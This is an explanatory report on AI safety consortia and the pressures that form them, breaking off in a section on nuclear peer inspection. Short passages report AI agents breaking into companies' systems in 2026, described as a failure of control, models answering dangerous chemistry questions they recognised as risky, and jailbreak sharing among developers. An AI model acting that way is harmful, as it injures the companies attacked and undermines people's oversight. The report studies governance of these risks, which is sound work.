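# AI safety consortia formed under pressure from disruption: historical precedents, membership and enforcement

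## What a safety consortium is, and what counts as disruption

An AI safety consortium is a standing body in which rival AI developers set, share or check safety rules, sometimes with governments and affected groups. Affected groups are people who bear a technology's harms without building it, such as workers, users and communities. The most important members are frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies compete hard, and one that slows down to test a model more carefully may lose customers to a faster rival. A consortium is one way to address that problem. Nuclear operators, airlines and stockbrokers all have such bodies, and since 2023 AI companies and governments have tried several times to create their own.

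### Four choices that define a consortium

Consortia vary widely, mainly in who sits on them, what they do, where their authority comes from and who funds them.

A safety consortium may include only AI developers, or also governments, universities, unions and users. In the simplest consortia, members warn each other about faults and attacks. More ambitious ones write standards, test models or inspect firms, and the strongest can fine, publicly reprimand or expel members. People often treat these tasks as one. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, argued in a May issue brief that even information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are separate tools, and that confusing them can produce a mechanism too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight.

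A consortium's authority can rest on consent alone, with members signing an agreement and free to leave if they dislike it. It can also rest on law. A statute may require firms to join, or it may create a statutory backstop, meaning a law that applies or a public regulator that intervenes when firms break or ignore a private body's rules. Funding from member fees usually comes with members' expertise, but also with some risk of capture, where a rule-maker serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Tax funding makes the consortium dependent on the current government instead of its members.

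Several other arrangements resemble a safety consortium. A trade association such as BSA | The Software Alliance also brings rivals together and is funded by their fees, but it mainly lobbies lawmakers on their behalf. A government agency does not have firms as members. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasted this with the far looser testing of AI. A treaty organisation has states as members. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and power companies cannot join it. A pledge has no organisation behind it. OODA Loop's *Will The AI Safety Institute* recalled that major AI companies promised in 2023 to watermark AI-generated content so that it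 could be identified as machine-made, but the promise created no standing body to judge whether they kept it.

### The AI bodies that existed before 2026

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to the plain definition. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. It had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified before a US House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). According to the Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the member firms make up its board and the firms' fees fund it. Its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues and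 the usual form of a trade association. It differs from a trade association in its purpose and its policy against lobbying.

The Forum sets conditions for joining but can require little of members afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The company must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, show that its internal safety reviews may delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations, and commit to at least three years of funding. A firm with no safety process would struggle to meet these conditions. But none of the Forum's three mandates includes inspecting a laboratory, holding back a model or fining a member.

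The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is a voluntary information-sharing agreement, announced in March 2025, to which all six members belong. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says the agreement covers weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to manipulate a model or break into it; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and the Forum plans to try sharing with frontier companies that aren't members. This is the Forum's own account, and it doesn't include how much firms shared or withheld. The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations, according to Meserole's figures.

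The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, launched the US AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024. It had more than 200 members, which made it far larger than the Frontier Model Forum. The founding list that OODA Loop reproduced includes the Forum itself, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, JPMorgan Chase, civil rights groups and dozens of universities. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, was a provisional member. The consortium's task was to develop guidelines for evaluating models, managing risk and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. It is hard to establish how much of this work the consortium did. In 2026 FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that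 NIST had not made public any record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, making it the NIST AI Consortium. More than 280 organisations have joined since the start. It now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. One of its six task groups, on chemical and biological security, is revived from the original consortium, and another writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then go to private standards organisations. Members sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST, which commits them to joint research but does not make the resulting guidelines binding. NIST asks newcomers for relevant technical capability and admits them first come, first served, whereas the Forum asks for evidence of a safety process.

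*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) treats the Forum and the NIST body as industry consortia and compares them with voluntary bodies in aviation and nuclear power. The comparison is useful, but the label "industry consortium" fits the Forum better, because a federal agency picks the NIST consortium's members and sets its agenda. The agency also changed the consortium's purpose and had existing members sign an amendment accepting the change. Since then, only part of the consortium's work has concerned safety.

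The government institutes have similar names, but they are agencies that test models, and developers are not members. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, also part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

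In the United States, developers can choose whether to take part. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* presents the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The centre gains access to models through agreements with developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. xAI made its agreement without ever having joined the Forum, the industry's own body. In August 2026 the White House finalised a wider framework for testing frontier models, which is also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not released the text.

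In one recent example of such testing, Scale AI worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that roughly 30 frontier models were right about half the time, with the best reaching about 67%. More troubling, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. CAISSI can report such a result to the developer and advise the rest of government, but it can't order a change as a car-safety regulator could.

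The centre is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News in November 2026. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and no permanent leader has followed. Two former officials said that the centre was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The investigation also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, though on 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. That draft covers method and does not replace the reports Congress had asked about in August, which were on how safely particular systems performed.

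The British institute, which has more money, has kept publishing tests of named models. In April 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meserole told the subcommittee that a version of the model had solved a complex simulated network that the institute built to test these abilities.

### Four kinds of disruption

In this report, disruption means harm or alarm serious enough to pressure firms or governments to act. The kind of disruption affects who gets blamed, who gets hurt and how long attention lasts. These in turn affect what sort of body people try to set up.

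A sudden accident is the simplest kind of disruption. It has a date and usually involves a named company. In summer 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of real companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised its framework for these tests weeks later. The timing suggests pressure but doesn't prove that the break-ins led to the framework, since officials had presumably been drafting it for a while before August. Attention after an accident tends to be intense and brief, unless an investigation or a second accident renews it.

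Blame for deliberate misuse is divided, because a developer can fairly reply that somebody else committed the crime. Meserole listed hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea who had used AI agents at every stage of an attack, and unskilled criminals who now build and sell AI-generated ransomware. The victims are often bystanders with weak defences, such as a water company or a local authority. Public attention may return with each attack, but much of it goes to the attackers. Misuse is also the kind of disruption that rival developers find easiest to work on together, because they face a common enemy and the cybersecurity industry has exchanged warnings about attacks for years. Most of what the Forum's members have agreed to share would help against misuse.

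In a near miss, chance or a last safeguard prevents the harm. Because nobody is hurt, there may be nobody to complain, and often only the firm's employees know what happened, so the event may never attract public attention. Near misses let firms learn without anyone being harmed, but they are easy to conceal, so a body that wants to hear about them has to give firms some reason to report them. Whether an event counts as a near miss or an accident depends partly on whose point of view is taken. The agents' break-ins in 2026 were accidents for the companies they entered, but closer to a near miss for everybody else, because the failure of control could have ended far worse.

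Slow, diffuse harm can't be traced to a single date. If AI removes jobs over several years, the losses are spread across many people and mixed with ordinary economic fluctuations, and no single developer is plainly at fault. Concern may never peak as it does after a crash, but it can last for years because unions keep raising it and it resurfaces at elections. A developers' consortium is poorly suited to this kind of harm. No test before release could settle whether a model will put accountants out of work, and accountants have no seat in the consortium. The Forum does require members to acknowledge societal risks, but its own work centres on weapons and serious cyberattacks. Of the early bodies, only the NIST consortium brought in an organisation tied to organised labour, and only provisionally.

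### A hard case: three competitors and no government

Suppose three rivals set up and fund a body themselves, and give no government any role. This is close to a real case. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch it without government oversight.

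A safety consortium is a permanent body with rival members that writes safety rules. Government involvement affects where a consortium's authority comes from, and so how strong it is, but not whether it qualifies as one. If three rival firms only signed a text, they would have made a pledge, and if they set up a body whose staff spent their time lobbying, they would have a trade association.

Still, consent gives a consortium only limited authority. Three firms can bind themselves for as long as each chooses to stay, but they cannot bind a fourth. Rivals who agree on when to release their products may also look like a cartel under competition law. The Forum already runs its information sharing under antitrust safeguards, and Meserole told the subcommittee that firms need clear guidance on what the law lets them share. Joint conditions for releasing a model would go much further than sharing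 a list of jailbreaks. Some of this could change without any change in membership. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the White House's voluntary accord with six developers, the director of national intelligence may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own members.

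## How disruption brings governments and rival firms to act together

The competition that puts a developer at a disadvantage if it slows down also affects governments, because a country that restrains its own developers may just help another country's. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argue that rapid progress on international rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. A crisis could have that effect. They don't want a crisis, and most of their advice is about preparing for one.

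The argument that a shock will produce a safety consortium assumes four conditions, each of which has gone unmet in some past crisis. The shock must make doing nothing worse than acting. Blame must fall on the whole industry, so that even careful firms have to take part. Somebody must have a workable design ready, and attention must last until that design is established.

### When inaction becomes expensive

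Political scientists call this kind of shock a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm that draws public attention to a problem and makes new policy possible. The term comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how the US government decides what to work on. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams that mostly run separately: problems, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics, which covers who holds office and what they think the public wants. Change becomes possible when someone joins the three. Officials overlook many problems until something draws their attention to them, and a disaster can do that.

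Thomas Birkland later narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it. He defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls on a definable place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same moment, so it is hard for firms and specialists to settle the matter quietly among themselves. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change anything.

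Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska supports the theory most clearly. Birkland found that public outrage over the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where the damage was hard to see and the politics were already polarised, had less concrete results.

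Other shocks have changed very little. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to conflict. When people already disagree bitterly about an issue, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem and crowd out the other's. Even a new law may change little, since many post-disaster laws just give existing programmes more money without checking whether they worked. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, with responses ranging from tighter standards and reorganised agencies to cosmetic measures that hide inaction. Looking only at the many disasters that preceded major reforms therefore overstates how often disasters lead to reform.

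A shock alone is not enough to make governments act together. Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises, including the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so no government could dismiss the collapse as a rival's problem. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers, the G20 group of large economies became the main forum for economic coordination, and regulators agreed the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this response to four conditions that were present at the same time: harm that hit the major powers alike, institutions that already existed, a cause that experts understood, and authority concentrated among a few decision-makers.

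COVID-19 did far more damage to human life, with more than 7 million deaths in the official count alone, but it led to much less cooperation. Governments disputed where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed each other. In many countries scientific advice became a partisan matter. The World Health Organization had no enforcement powers, and the pandemic agreement its member states have since adopted still lacks binding commitments on basic points such as fair access to vaccines. Climate change, which Wilkinson and colleagues offer as a further warning, has led to the same disputes over who caused the harm and who should pay.

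Wilkinson and colleagues' four conditions are plausible, but three cases can't show which of them matters. The financial crisis met all four, so any one could have been the main reason governments acted together. They also acknowledge that people still dispute how well the response to that crisis worked. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that an AI accident would unite governments. The leading developers are mostly American, with Chinese firms behind them, so a serious accident would probably begin with an identifiable company in one of two rival countries. Experts might also disagree about why the model behaved as it did. Both features would make the accident more like the pandemic than the financial crisis.

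### Blame that falls on the whole industry

Rival firms have their own motive to act together, whether or not governments agree, because one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King's 2008 study of American chemical companies, compares this common exposure to a shared fishery. Any firm can ruin the public's tolerance of the whole industry, just as any fisherman can ruin a stock of fish that none of them owns.

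Damage spreads from one firm to others in at least two ways. Outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they judge the whole group. According to research that Barnett and King cite, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors had a larger stock market loss than the company that made the recall. Regulators may also punish every firm because they can't identify the culprit. The US government didn't know which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the Superfund clean-up.

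Barnett and King then tested whether a crisis makes firms more exposed to each other's accidents and whether a joint body reduces that exposure. The crisis was the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and the joint body was Responsible Care, the safety programme that the chemical industry's trade association set up afterwards. An accident at one firm harmed other firms more after the crisis than before it, and less once the programme existed. This is better evidence than most because they measured the problem both before and after the solution, while many earlier studies had looked at an existing body and guessed what it was for.

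Barnett and King's result concerns harm to other firms rather than to the public. They point out that earlier studies of several well-known self-regulatory bodies had found benefits to the industry but no evidence that members behaved better. A consortium could therefore protect each member from the effects of the others' accidents, as its founders want, without preventing many accidents. An outsider looking only at the calm that followed would find it hard to tell whether members had become safer.

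Common exposure also disappears if outsiders can tell the firms apart. A developer with a good safety record would then rather advertise it and let a careless rival take the blame, and might also win the rival's customers. How far AI firms share a reputation probably depends on who is judging. A business buying a coding assistant can compare models, but a voter frightened by a cyberattack may not know or care which company's model the attackers used.

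### A design that somebody has already written

The response to the financial crisis was fast partly because governments relied mostly on existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board, which now coordinates financial rules between countries, replaced the Financial Stability Forum. Central banks already had staff, data and emergency powers. In Kingdon's terms, the solutions had developed in their own stream before the problem arrived.

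The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is a smaller test of this point. This ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day. It reached over a third of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service hospitals and cost the service £92 million. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. A lone researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web address. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain had recently created a National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical credibility let it coordinate companies and hospitals. The government afterwards centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Internationally, the attack helped to clarify which targets states regard as off limits but otherwise produced very little, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. The British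 and international outcomes differed largely because of the institutions and procedures already in place.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments write "off-the-shelf" agreements now. The model is the amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. American officials had drafted the text years before countries were ready to adopt it at Kigali in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues want an AI agreement's scope, main duties and enforcement fixed in advance, with other parts that negotiators can swap to fit the crisis. They also want companies to build emergency channels into existing industry bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members already exchange warnings about jailbreaks, is an obvious candidate.

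Preparing proposals in advance also has a drawback, because they serve whoever wrote them. Poorer countries suffered from the banking crisis but had little say in the rules that followed, because rich countries dominated the institutions that wrote them. In AI, developers have most of the expertise and the resources to keep proposals ready, so a legislature that wants a finished text during an emergency may adopt theirs. Without a prepared text, legislatures have to improvise, and Wilkinson and colleagues expect rules written after an unprepared-for crisis to be badly designed and prone to failure. As a partial solution, Balleisen and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent expert investigative agency. It can establish what caused a disaster before anyone settles on a remedy, and its staff need not come from the firms involved.

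### How long attention lasts

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle that still fits most scandals. The public makes an "alarmed discovery" of a problem and demands action, then loses interest after learning what a solution would cost. Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that supporters of a new rule therefore have to attach it to the event while the alarm lasts. Opponents can stall without winning the argument, by asking for a study or another round of consultation until the discussion moves from the victims to the cost. Birkland's own work looked for effects over the two years after an event, though he says some fade much sooner and others last much longer.

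According to DeLeo and colleagues, a single event usually fails to open a policy window. Windows open instead as experience with the same problem accumulates. This fits the AI record better than one great catastrophe does, since several smaller incidents might sustain attention that would have faded after any one of them.

Reformers can also use a period of attention to create rules that keep working even after attention fades. After 2008, regulators began scoring the world's largest banks, and any bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. The equivalent in AI would be a measured level of capability or a type of accident that automatically triggers a duty. Wilkinson and colleagues propose "red lines" of this kind, agreed before a crisis.

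Waiting for a disaster would still be unwise. People would be hurt, and the reaction might not be the one that safety advocates want. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that one large accident could turn the public against AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. CNAS treats the loss of the technology as the main harm. Someone who wants advanced AI to develop more slowly might see that loss as a benefit, but would still be relying on fear to produce the right restrictions. The best reason to study crises is to learn what to have ready, so that a near miss or a small accident is enough to bring governments and firms to act together.

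### What a firm will accept under threat of law

Common exposure to disruption gives an industry a reason to act, but it doesn't explain why an individual firm would contribute its share. Segerson and Miceli (1998) argued in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that polluters sign such agreements because they expect something worse if they refuse, an explanation that carries over easily to AI firms.

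The game has three moves. A regulator offers the firm an agreement. The firm accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. Refusal therefore carries an expected cost of p times the cost of the law, and a firm that cares only about cost will sign whenever

voluntary cost ≤ p × cost of the law.

According to SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, lecture slides based on Charles Kolstad's textbook on environmental economics, the regulator turns down any agreement worth less to society than p times the net benefit of the law. The firm's maximum is normally higher than the regulator's minimum, which leaves room for an agreement, because a firm can meet a given standard more cheaply by choosing its own methods than by following a statute.

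Suppose a law would cost a developer 100 units, and the developer puts the chance of the law passing at 0.3. An accident raises that estimate to 0.7, and the developer signs a pledge to do safety work costing 70 units. A year later, the public is thinking about something else and the estimate is back at 0.3.

| Moment | p | Most the firm would accept | The pledge costing 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 0.3 | 30 | The firm would refuse it |
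| At the peak | 0.7 | 70 | The firm just accepts it |
| After attention fades | 0.3 | 30 | Keeping it costs 40 more than the expected cost of leaving |

The firm now does better by leaving, even though the pledge hasn't changed. Instead of leaving openly, it could do 30 worth of the work, keep its name on the list and overstate the result, which would be hard to detect without an inspector.

A pledge of 30 would have survived, but it would have secured less than the firm was willing to do at the peak. It is better to use the peak to make leaving expensive. In this example, an exit penalty of 40 closes the gap. Early spending also closes it. If the pledge obliged the firm to put an unrecoverable 50 into a testing laboratory at once, only 20 would remain to be paid, which is less than the 30 it would risk by quitting. Legislators could also pass a statutory backstop at the peak that takes effect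 if the agreement fails, so that breaking the pledge would itself push p back up.

The threat affects how much safety the public gets as well as how much the firm spends. Suppose the law would require ten units of safety work at a cost of 10 each, but a firm choosing its own methods could do each for 8. If the probability p that the law passes is 0.7, the firm would agree to 8.75 units. At 0.3 it would agree to only 3.75, and at 0.8 the voluntary agreement would match the law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, find more generally that a stronger threat usually leads to more protection and that a strong enough one can bring the best possible outcome, though they don't claim that it always will.

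When several firms are involved, each may be tempted to free-ride, gaining from the others' restraint without restraining itself. If the legislature will be satisfied once five of six developers sign, the sixth can stay out and still avoid the law. All six can reason this way, and Segerson and Miceli find that the temptation makes an agreement less likely. The developers could agree that nothing takes effect unless everybody joins, but that would give each of them a veto.

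The simple model also treats p, the chance of a law, as given. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) makes it the result of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. In the example above, lowering p from 0.7 to 0.5 would reduce the largest pledge the firm has to consider from 70 to 50, so the firm would pay up to 20 for lobbying that achieved this. Glachant still finds that agreements leave society better off. By contrast, *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out stronger ones. The same agreement could fit either account, so judging it would require knowing how likely the law was before lobbying began.

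### The United States in 2026

The American events of 2026 offer an imperfect test. They began without an accident, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved good enough at breaking into computer systems to alarm officials and business leaders. This fits Birkland's definition, under which an event may reveal future harm without causing any. It put pressure on government first and then on the firms.

President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office and resisted most regulation since. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument inside the administration before it changed course. Lewis Brisbois, another law firm, says new frontier models prompted the change. The president still pulled an earlier version of the order because of concern that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to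 Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models were powerful enough to count (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers of those models could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The government offered firms an agreement but said little about what would happen to a firm that refused.

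The same month, the government showed firms that it could intervene without a new statute. It used export controls to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

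The threat wasn't quite the one in Segerson and Miceli's model, because a firm can plan for a law more easily than for a phone call that holds up a product in the week of its release. The model's inequality still works if the expected cost of such interventions is added to the right-hand side. If a developer sees a 0.3 chance of a law costing 100 and a separate 0.2 chance of a sudden restriction that would cost as much, it should be willing to pay 50 for an arrangement that removes both. The restrictions also weakened the idea that a careful firm could let a rival take the blame, since the government acted against Anthropic first and then against OpenAI within weeks.

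By July the companies were complaining about the ad hoc reviews, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent body to check models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published proposals for regulation within five weeks. All three wanted outside testing before release, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted industry to pay for it.

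The simple model does not explain why firms would ask for rules that are supposed to threaten them. They may have expected predictable rules to cost less than unpredictable ones. SRCC's slides give a less flattering explanation, that a firm sometimes acts pre-emptively to promote rules that disadvantage its competitors. Axios noted that certification would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for three companies that already employ the lawyers and security teams. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a Canadian developer, made the accusation directly in September, calling the dominant American labs a "cartel". A firm can have both reasons for supporting the same proposal.

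State law was another source of pressure. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that states including New York and California were passing laws on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws in return for a federal framework. A developer may support a single national rule to avoid complying with several state laws, or because the national rule would be weaker.

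The government faced pressure both for and against more oversight of AI. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and AI-related shares fell. Claims Journal reported that officials then hurried to give the industry more clarity. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, blamed the Chinese advance partly on America's push for government approval of models. Foreign competition can make a government more reluctant to act, even when accidents give it reason to. That summer companies also disclosed break-ins by AI agents, which added to the pressure for oversight, and the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August.

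In September, the pressure came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him. Two days later Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, warned that AI might kill everyone and that time to prevent it could be running out. The Straits Times reported these warnings alongside responses from the president, who called them "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called such talk irresponsible.

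Despite the president's dismissal, OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, which suggests that the threat of a federal law was not the developers' only motive. Timing partly explains this, since The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had been talking before Amodei's public appeal. The events of that week may have sped up the project, but they can't have started it. The developers also answer to people other than legislators. SRCC's slides list employees and investors among the groups that can push a firm into voluntary action, and public resignations by researchers are a problem for a laboratory whatever the White House says. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering stock market listings, which gave both another reason to want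 settled rules.

The evidence to September suggests that the shock made inaction more damaging for a government that had been hostile to regulation, and that the government's improvised response made it more damaging for the firms. Blame spread across the leading developers fairly quickly. There were many designs, nearly all from inside the industry. It was much less certain that attention would last, and the voluntary accord that six developers made with the White House soon afterwards contained the kind of pledge warned against in the worked example.

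Banks did best among the groups that stood to suffer from AI but didn't build it. They feared AI-assisted attacks on their systems, and the Treasury plan would have given them, along with the AI industry, a larger role in setting safety standards. Financial firms are few, rich and used to dealing with the Treasury. Workers and households had no comparable place in the plan. The June order didn't address their concerns either. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarised it as covering cybersecurity, voluntary review and action against cybercrime.

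### Jobs and power bills as a political force

Slow economic harm can reach politicians through what Kingdon called indicators, as distinct from focusing events. An indicator, such as the unemployment rate, can put a problem on the agenda by getting steadily worse. Indicators usually work slowly, but DeLeo and colleagues point to the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when case counts rose so fast that they had much the same effect as a sudden disaster. Job losses from AI could have a similar effect if several large employers cut staff in the same few months. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to affect almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, although a job can be affected without disappearing.

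Elections create a deadline for responding to slow harms, which otherwise lack one. They can also replace decision-makers, although they aren't focusing events in Birkland's sense because everybody knows when they will happen. The campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections to Congress addressed jobs and the power bills that voters connected with data centres. People whose electricity costs more each month don't need an expert to explain the grievance, and they are reminded of it with every bill.

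Grievances over lost jobs and higher electricity prices put pressure on candidates first, and on developers only through them. Safety testing by a developers' body can't restore those jobs or lower those prices. In the short run, workers and bill-payers mainly gained attention from the campaign, because a newly elected Congress wouldn't sit until January 2027.

People harmed by AI disruption might later gain something more like the Superfund fee on all chemical producers than a safety consortium. A levy on AI companies to retrain workers, or a rule that data centres pay for the power lines they need, would follow the same logic and wouldn't require proof that any one model had put anyone out of work. Developers have less reason to volunteer for such measures than for shared testing, which might prevent an accident that would hurt them all. A levy mostly moves money from them to somebody else,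 so governments would have to rely almost entirely on the threat of a law to get them to agree.

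## Inspection by peers in nuclear power

Several years before chemical companies set up Responsible Care, American nuclear operators agreed to a more demanding system, peer inspection, in which experienced staff from other companies visit a plant and judge how safely it runs. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), based in Atlanta, organises the visits. Every US company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant is a member. Simpson and colleagues took four of their eight lessons for AI consortia from nuclear power.

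### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water poured out, the operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor core melted. Essentially the same failure had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant, where a shift supervisor worked out the cause in time to prevent damage. Devanney, a blogger who wants to replace the present system of nuclear regulation, writes that nobody told the rest of the industry about it.

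Operators at other plants were little better prepared. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* reports that federal rules let people run a reactor if they had finished high school, had worked in power plants for two years, including one year at a nuclear plant, and had scored 70 per cent in an exam. Their training covered daily routine and minor faults but very little on emergencies.

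President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. It concluded that people had caused the accident more than equipment had, as Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reported. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) called for strict regulation but warned that meeting government requirements doesn't guarantee safety. The commission also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations. It recommended a system for collecting operating experience from every plant and sharing it quickly with the others, which might have spread the news from Davis-Besse before the accident.

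The utilities had started before the commission reported that October. Their *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* described a body with about 200 staff and an annual budget of $11 million. Teams of four to six would visit each plant, probably once a year, discuss their findings with the utility and send it a report. The plan contained no penalties. INPO was created in December 1979, nine months after the accident, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which later studied it as a possible model for oil companies.

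In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, James Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, credits its fast start to a shared crisis, an ultimatum that made membership mandatory, and one strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power. The start was less smooth than he suggests. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. Senior executives then reviewed it and gave it more authority. INPO therefore gained some of its power over the utilities after they had joined.

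### Paying for another company's accident

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed study of INPO, found that each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before the Three Mile Island accident. Afterwards, utility executives had to treat the worst-run plant in the country as a threat to their own plants.

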